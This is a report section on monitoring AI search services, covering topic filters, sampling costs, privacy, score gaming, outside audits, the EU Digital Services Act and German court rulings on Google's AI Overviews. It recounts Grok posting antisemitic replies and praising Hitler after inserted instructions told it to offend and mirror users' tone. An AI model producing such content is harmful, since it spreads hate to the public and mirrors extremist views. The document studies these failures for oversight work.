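A ban on exact phrases is fast and precise, but it only blocks questions that use those phrases. Suppose users ask the invented service for the normal range of a blood test 2,000 times a day, and two common wordings account for 20% of those questions. Banning the two wordings would stop 400 answers a day and let the other 1,600 through.

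To block all answers about blood tests, the operator needs software that recognises questions on that topic. Suppose the system receives a million questions a day, 2,000 of them about blood tests. A filter that recognises 95% of those stops 1,900 answers a day, but if it also wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 998,000 questions, it withholds 4,990 unrelated answers. The operator can block specific phrases for the first few hours while staff build and test the topic filter.

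An exact ban can also hide a fault. If an operator repeats the reported query as a probe, the answer will be gone and the problem will look solved. The probe set should therefore include abbreviations, rewordings and questions about similar tests. The British Liver Trust welcomed Google's change but warned that the same question, worded differently, might still produce a misleading Overview.

How wide a class of summaries to suspend is partly a judgement about risk. In their 2025 report, the charities called for Google to suspend all AI summaries on health topics in the UK until it had fixed the problems with accuracy and safety. Google left Overviews on cancer and mental health in place and told the Guardian that they linked to well-known and reputable sources. Suspending all health summaries would have protected more patients from errors like the one about liver tests, but it would also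 have removed correct answers, including some that tell people to seek urgent care.

Some faults call for a correction instead of a ban. The Guardian found an Overview that described a pap test as a test for vaginal cancer, when it screens for cervical cancer. When Tom's Guide repeated a search on vaginal cancer symptoms, an Overview still appeared but now made the distinction. Another Overview treated primary and secondary progressive multiple sclerosis as consecutive stages, although they are separate diagnoses. The MS Society published a page that answered the specific question, and the Overview became correct. The charity had noticed the error only by chance, and the Patient Information Forum calls this kind of repair unsustainable for organisations with few resources.

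### Sixteen hours of Grok

In July 2025, xAI completely switched off its chatbot Grok's replies to public posts on X. Users tag Grok in these posts, often to check facts or get current events explained. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that on July 8 Grok had posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and at one point had called itself "MechaHitler".

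xAI published its explanation on X later that week, and *Groks instructies* reproduces the text. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to code outside the language model added a set of old instructions to Grok's prompts. xAI tested the instructions separately to find the ones that had caused the behaviour. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and others told it to match a post's tone and to reply like a human. Together they led Grok to repeat and reinforce the extremist views in the posts it was answering.

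Staff noticed the replies on the morning of July 8 and disabled Grok on X at about 3:13 p.m. By then the fault had been live for 16 hours, including at least three after staff noticed the replies. xAI does not report how many replies the fault affected. The fault was in the code that supplied the language model's instructions, so replacing the model would not have helped. An operator that wants to restore a previous version therefore has to store the code and instructions along with the model.

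The old instructions also told Grok not to provide links or citations. If its replies had normally included links, counting the links could have revealed a sharp drop within the first hour, before anyone read the replies.

xAI deleted the instructions, simulated the posts that had triggered the bad replies to confirm the repair, and said that it had added "observability systems" (tools for recording what happens inside a running service) and new steps before release. It gave no details of either. It had made a similar promise two months earlier, after an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. CNBC Africa reported then that xAI would create a team to monitor responses around the clock and catch incidents that automated systems missed. Yet an update late in the evening apparently went unnoticed until morning. *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from Senator Hickenlooper's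 office, asked xAI what tests it runs before updates and referred to the additional checks it had promised in May.

The incident continued to affect Grok after the repair. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that Grok 4, a new version of the model, had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI changed the instructions again. Removing a faulty update does not remove the text it produced, which an AI search system can later retrieve as a source.

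### People who have already read the answer

Stopping a fault doesn't help people who have already read the faulty answers. xAI said on the day of the incident that it was removing the offensive posts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). It could do this because the replies were public. An AI Overview appears on one person's screen, and the operator has nothing left to delete once that person closes the page.

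Neither xAI's list of corrective steps nor Google's statements about the liver tests mention contacting people who had seen the answers. It is unclear whether any other AI search service contacts users in such cases. Some patients may have learned by accident that the liver test answers were faulty. Geo News reports that the top result for the affected searches was often the Guardian's article about the answers' removal.

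The case for telling people is strongest when the possible harm is serious and they can still prevent it. Someone who skipped a liver appointment in October because an Overview made their result look normal could still book one in January. A correction would help less if someone had already put ten times the proper dose of weedkiller on a lawn, though it might remind them to keep their dog off the grass. The service also seems more responsible for correcting a statement it wrote than a page it only linked to. The Patient Information Forum reports that a German court has treated Overviews as Google's own words.

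The main objections to contacting readers are practical. The operator has to keep a record of who received which answer, and a list of people who asked about liver disease is itself a risk to their privacy. A notice could also reveal a health search to someone else who uses the same computer. Many people search without signing in, which makes them hard to contact.

The operator also has to know which answers were faulty. If a fault affects 2% of the example service's answers for 54 hours, an operator with good records would need to send only 45,000 notices. Without those records, it would have to send one for each of the 2.25 million answers from that period. Of those notices, 98% would be unnecessary, and people who often received false warnings would soon start to ignore real ones.

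Some ways of notifying users don't require a contact list. A service that keeps users' past conversations could attach a correction to the faulty answer, where users would see it if they returned. A search engine could show a correction above the results for similar questions. It could also publish a list of withdrawn answers, with the affected dates and wordings, which doctors and charities could pass on. Google's policy of not commenting on individual removals rules out such a list.

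Operators also know little about what happened to readers. In November 2026 Liver UK (2026), formerly the British Liver Trust, joined other charities in asking the British government for safety standards for AI health information and for monitoring of its effects on patient safety. Hospitals and doctors would have to supply much of the evidence for this monitoring.

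## What monitoring costs and who can do it

Monitoring an AI search system takes time and money from its users and operator. It also reduces privacy and the number of useful answers users get. This section illustrates these trade-offs with the invented service, which gives a million answers a day, 1,000 of which could harm a reader. The prices and speeds below are also invented.

### Speed

Suppose the model writes 50 words a second, an answer has 200 words, and checking the finished answer for support takes two seconds. If the system holds back the whole answer until the check ends, the user sees nothing for six seconds. If it shows the words as the model writes them, the user can start reading sooner, but the system can't withdraw a bad answer until six seconds have passed. By then, someone who reads four words a second will have read 24 words. The lawn answer gave the tenfold dose in its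 first sentence, which was 15 words long, so this reader would have finished that sentence about two seconds before the withdrawal.

The system could instead check each sentence as soon as the model has written it. The first sentence would appear after a little over two seconds, and the rest would follow at writing speed. But the system cannot determine from one sentence whether the answer will later include a safety warning.

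A two-second delay on each of a million daily answers adds up to 556 hours of waiting a day. If the check catches 850 of the 1,000 harmful answers, users wait a total of about 39 minutes for each one it stops. That figure is about two minutes for the 50,000 daily questions about medicines, chemicals and emergencies, but more than six hours, spread over about 11,000 people, for all other questions. An operator could therefore reasonably check the three risky topics inline and only sample the others, but about 85 more harmful answers a day would then reach readers than if it checked everything.

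### Coverage

If a judge costs one cent per answer, judging all one million answers costs $10,000 a day, and judging a random 1% costs $100. The sample would contain about 10 of the 1,000 harmful answers and miss the rest. The number in the sample would usually vary between 4 and 17 by chance, so the rate of harmful answers could rise by half without being noticeable on any one day.

Small faults are even harder to find. If a fault produces ten harmful answers a day, a 1% sample has about a 10% chance of including at least one of them, so on average the first would take more than ten days to appear. If all 10,000 sampled answers came from the three risky topics, they would reveal about 180 of the 900 harmful answers on those topics, but none of the 100 on other subjects.

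People cost far more than a model judge. If a reviewer needs three minutes per answer, reading the 1% sample takes 500 hours a day, the work of about 63 full-time reviewers. Rao and colleagues report that participants in NIST's workshops said organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost. Participants also had trouble hiring qualified experts. One warned that an organisation without enough of them could develop "blind spots and overconfidence", which suggests that a cheap monitor run by inexperienced staff could be worse than its price implies.

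### Sensitivity

A more sensitive check catches more harmful answers but also withholds more useful ones. Whether to withhold a flagged answer depends on the probability p that it is harmful, the harm h from showing a harmful answer, and the loss v from withholding a useful one. Withholding is worthwhile if

ph > (1 − p)v, or h/v > (1 − p)/p

In the earlier base-rate calculation, a check that wrongly flagged 10% of harmless answers produced about 118 false flags for each true one. Blocking every flagged answer is then worthwhile only if a harmful answer is at least 118 times as bad as a withheld useful one. Without a check, the service gives 999 harmless answers for each harmful one, so shutting down the service is worthwhile only if a harmful answer is more than 999 times as bad. An operator who thinks a harmful answer is 500 times as bad should block the flagged answers and keep the service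 running. An operator who thinks it is 50 times as bad needs a more accurate check or a milder response, such as a warning.

Nobody can measure this ratio exactly, but operators and researchers make similar judgements whenever they set a threshold. Luo and colleagues made such a judgement when they called their defence's 10.7% loss of information minor.

The loss also depends on what replaces the answer. Common Sense Media argues that a service should favour vigilance over precision when someone shows signs of a crisis, because offering a helpline to a person who doesn't need one does no harm. It judged that 214 of its test prompts for each Google feature called for a helpline or medical referral. AI Overviews gave an appropriate one for 58% of these prompts and AI Mode for 77%. In one case, a tester hinted at suicidal thoughts, and AI Mode returned only links, some to forums where users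 discuss such thoughts.

When staff can review only some of the flags, a less sensitive check can help them find more harmful answers. Suppose they can read 500 flags a day. The check with many false alarms catches 850 harmful answers but produces 100,750 flags, so a random 500 would include only about four harmful answers. A less sensitive check that catches 500 harmful answers and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones produces 1,499 flags, and a random 500 would include about 167 harmful answers. Target accepted more misses for a similar reason when it chose a prompt for MOSS that gave its reviewers fewer alarms. However, the harmful answers that a less sensitive check misses never reach a reviewer, even if the company later hires more.

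### Privacy

People ask search engines about symptoms, debts and religious doubts that they may not have mentioned to anyone. To find out why an answer gave the wrong dose, an engineer needs to see the question, the retrieved passages and the full answer. When Anthropic investigated its three faults in 2025, its privacy rules slowed the work by limiting engineers' access to conversations.

Removing names is not enough to keep users anonymous. Rao and colleagues cite research on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user), according to which timestamps and activity details in an incident report could help an outsider identify the user. Someone who searches for a rare illness, a local clinic and a bus timetable within ten minutes may be easy to recognise.

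Another approach is to report only patterns across many conversations, as Anthropic's tool Clio does. Its developers describe a trade-off between privacy and the amount of detail in the results. Suppose an AI search operator's monitoring tool hides any topic with fewer than 1,000 questions a day. If 40 people a day ask about a rare medicine and all get a wrong dose, the tool reports their questions only as part of a broader category. If that category contains 20,000 questions about medicines, the 40 wrong answers raise its error rate by only 0.2 percentage points. Lowering the minimum to 20 would reveal the fault, but a report on such a small group might also reveal who was in it.

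Clio's developers also acknowledge that the tool cannot definitively determine what a user intended, and that the patterns it finds may not apply to other AI systems. Both limits matter for AI search, where the same question about a fatal dose could come from a nurse, a novelist or someone in danger. Workshop participants pointed out that the stakes are different for children and doctors, but finding out who a user is may require collecting more personal data.

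An operator could use summaries to detect faults, keep full records for a short time, and let a few engineers read those records only after an alarm. The summaries would still miss small faults, and the full records could still be stolen. Deleting the records sooner reduces that risk but makes it harder to diagnose faults discovered weeks later.

### When a score becomes the target

Several workshop participants brought up Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. In monitoring, a team rewarded for a score may find ways to raise it without improving the service.

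A team could easily raise the share of answers fully supported by their sources just by shortening the answers, since an answer with fewer claims is more likely to pass. The deleted claims may include useful advice, such as keeping dogs off the grass. This is a particular danger in health answers, where Agnoli and colleagues found that omissions were already the main weakness.

An operator can pair the score with a second score that would fall if the team took the shortcut, such as completeness. It can also have people outside the team grade a separate sample by a standard the team doesn't see. These grades are harder to exploit, but they give engineers less guidance on what to fix.

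Participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data is easy to get. In AI search, counting broken links is easier than finding out whether a patient understood a test result. Similarly, the monitoring research that Naveed and colleagues reviewed focused much more on technical matters, such as model performance and drift, than on the responsible use of machine learning, and the tools for technical matters were more mature.

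### Operators and outsiders

Operators can monitor a service most closely, but they also have the most to lose from publishing what they find. They can read the logs, compare an answer with the passages behind it and change the system the same day. Rao and colleagues list several reasons for operators to stay quiet, including legal exposure, trade secrets, competition and a lack of rewards for reporting incidents. Participants also said that companies have no reason to build monitoring until customers want it. One asked how anyone could trust companies to monitor their own compliance when compliance failures are so common.

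Even the operator may have only some of the relevant records. If one company supplies the model, another the search index and a third the website, each holds different records. The model's supplier, for example, may never learn that an answer was bad.

Outsiders can publish without the company's permission, but they see only the answers to their own questions. For its review of Google, Common Sense Media ran 2,624 test interactions between May 19 and July 1, 2026, using accounts set up for children aged 11 and 15. It ran all the tests in the San Francisco Bay Area, and some answers named local hospitals, so results elsewhere may differ. The review can estimate how often Google missed a crisis in the test prompts, but only Google could try to measure how many children type such things and what they see when they do.

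Outsiders also struggle to confirm repairs. Google told the reviewers that it had made changes to address some of the prompts in the report, but they had not verified this before publication. They would need to test new wordings as well as the original prompts, as with the liver-test searches. Participants in NIST's workshops complained that outside evaluations are often one-off, and asked how to build lasting arrangements for continuous testing.

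| Who monitors | What they see | What they can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Questions, passages, instructions and answers | Change or withdraw answers | Has reasons to keep findings private |
| Model supplier | Requests to its model and the replies | Repair or replace the model | May not see the search results or the final page |
| Outside auditor | Answers to its own questions | Publish findings | Cannot measure how common a fault is in real use |
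| Person or company named in an answer | Statements about themselves | Complain or sue | Has to come across the answer first |

Cooperation could fill some of these gaps, but the arrangements for it are immature. Each AI incident database uses its own criteria, and participants said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. For example, Google withdrew the liver-test answers only after a newspaper took up the charities' findings. One participant did not know where to report bad model behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

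Rao and colleagues leave open who should monitor, who has to repair what a monitor finds, how often to check, and how to combine automated checks with human ones. For AI search, the most urgent of these questions is probably who has to make repairs. A charity can discover a dangerous answer, but if nobody at the company has a duty to respond, the answer may go uncorrected for months.

### What the Digital Services Act adds

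The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, allows the European Commission to designate a search engine as "very large" if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The search engine must then assess the systemic risks of its service at least once a year, take steps to reduce them, pay for a yearly independent audit and give vetted researchers access to data. Google Search, which includes AI Overviews, has had this status since 2023. The Commission designates services one at a time, so an AI search product outside an existing search engine needs its own designation before these duties apply.

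*Informationsroulette bei den Landtagswahlen*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, describes how AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation, used Google's interface for researchers in July 2026 to send almost 4,500 queries about elections in three German states. Google showed Overviews much less often for election questions than for non-political ones. It never showed them for questions about opinion polls, but did for 40% to 50% of questions about parties and candidates. Overviews were also rarer for questions about Saxony-Anhalt than for those about Berlin or Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania.

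AlgorithmWatch concluded that Google probably takes special measures for elections, but it could not work out what they were, and Google does not disclose its criteria. The interface let the researchers ask thousands of questions without typing them by hand, but they saw only the results of Google's decisions, so they could not tell a deliberate rule from a fault.

A yearly assessment is also too slow to catch most of the faults described so far. The GPT-4o update was live for about five days and Grok's old instructions for 16 hours. An audit could check whether an operator has a working monitor, but it could not replace one.

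### The Munich ruling

Courts can also give operators a reason to monitor. On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in AI Overviews (LG München I, 2026). The case concerned a publishing house that runs the online shop Verlagshaus24, and one of its subsidiaries. In January, someone searched for the shop's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The Overview began with "Yes" and said the publisher was known for dubious business practices. It connected the publisher with unrelated companies and cited a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

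The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on February 2. Google replied the same day that it could not process the complaint at that email address and directed them to an online form. They used the form, but a search on February 10 still produced a similar Overview. On February 24, Google asked for more information. Later Overviews warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Google told the court that a revision through machine learning had removed the disputed text.

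The case depended on a distinction in German law, explained in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026). A search engine that only lists other people's pages is an "indirect interferer" and is liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had limited search engines' duty in this way because the internet would be unusable without them, and they could not check every page they list. A "direct interferer" is responsible for its own statements.

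The Munich court put Google in the second group for three reasons: the Overview contained a newly worded summary and assessment of its sources along with new advice, it included claims that appeared in none of the linked pages, and Google alone controlled the algorithms that produced it. The court also found that the older justification did not apply, because people can use the internet without Overviews and Google could check an Overview against the pages behind it. That comparison is in effect a support check, which might well have caught this error, since the cited article did not mention the publisher.

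Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI text blindly. The court replied that an author is normally still liable for a statement even if readers can disprove it. It added that Overviews would be much less useful if readers had to check every link. It ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The text had already disappeared, but the court still issued the order because Google had not given a binding promise to keep it from returning.

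Google disagreed with the ruling. It told The Decoder that Overviews reflect information on the web and that "people can dig deeper and verify" (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). Foo (2026), in *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules*, reports that Google planned to appeal and said the case was about "specific and narrow errors". No appeal court decided the matter. Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* reports, citing The Decoder, that Google settled first.

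Other German courts have since reached different conclusions. In June, a Berlin court treated Overviews as a new format for search results in a trademark case about imitation perfumes. That case differs importantly from the Munich one because the Overview accurately repeated what other websites said. In September, a court in Aachen followed the Munich ruling after AI Mode attributed another man's court proceedings to a local doctor. The doctor had sent Google a detailed explanation in late August, and Google replied in mid-September that it would do nothing. The Federal Court of Justice may still address the wider question, because a related case from Hamm can be appealed there, according to Vetrugno.

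### Does liability encourage operators to look?

Operators have a reason not to monitor if they are liable only for errors they know about. Suppose a service makes 100 false statements about companies in a year, and five of the companies complain. An operator without a monitor has to act on only those five errors. An operator whose monitor finds 80 may have to act on all 80, if a court treats an internal alarm as knowledge.

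Under direct liability, a company can obtain an order against a false statement whether or not the operator knew about it, so monitoring is worthwhile if it costs less than the disputes it prevents. An operator that finds and corrects 80 of the 100 errors before anyone complains would expect about one complaint instead of five.

German law is not yet that clear. The Munich court left open whether the duty to check begins only when someone reports a possible violation, because the publishers had reported theirs twice. A Hamburg court had taken a similar approach in September 2025, after an Overview included made-up customer criticism of a company. etailment's *Google-KI-Übersicht* (2026) explains that the court required Google to respond once the affected company had shown that a statement was false, but did not make it liable for every error. Such a rule gives operators much more reason to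 handle complaints quickly than to search for errors that nobody has reported.

A monitor's records can also help or hurt an operator in court. The Munich judges noted that Google had not shown that it or its AI had checked the claims in any way. Stored passages and check results could provide that evidence. But if the records show that the monitor flagged a statement and the operator displayed it anyway, they could support a damages claim where fault matters. An operator may therefore monitor more but publish less, and outsiders would learn little from the extra monitoring.

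These rulings also protect only some of the people whom a false answer can hurt. A publisher can sue over its reputation, but a patient whom an Overview falsely reassures about a liver test has no such claim. Operators that respond mainly to lawsuits may check statements about companies more carefully than statements about medicines. They could also avoid disputes by withholding every Overview that links a company with fraud, but readers would then lose accurate warnings. The later Overview in the Munich case, which distinguished the publisher from the dubious company, was more useful to the publisher and its customers than no Overview would have been.
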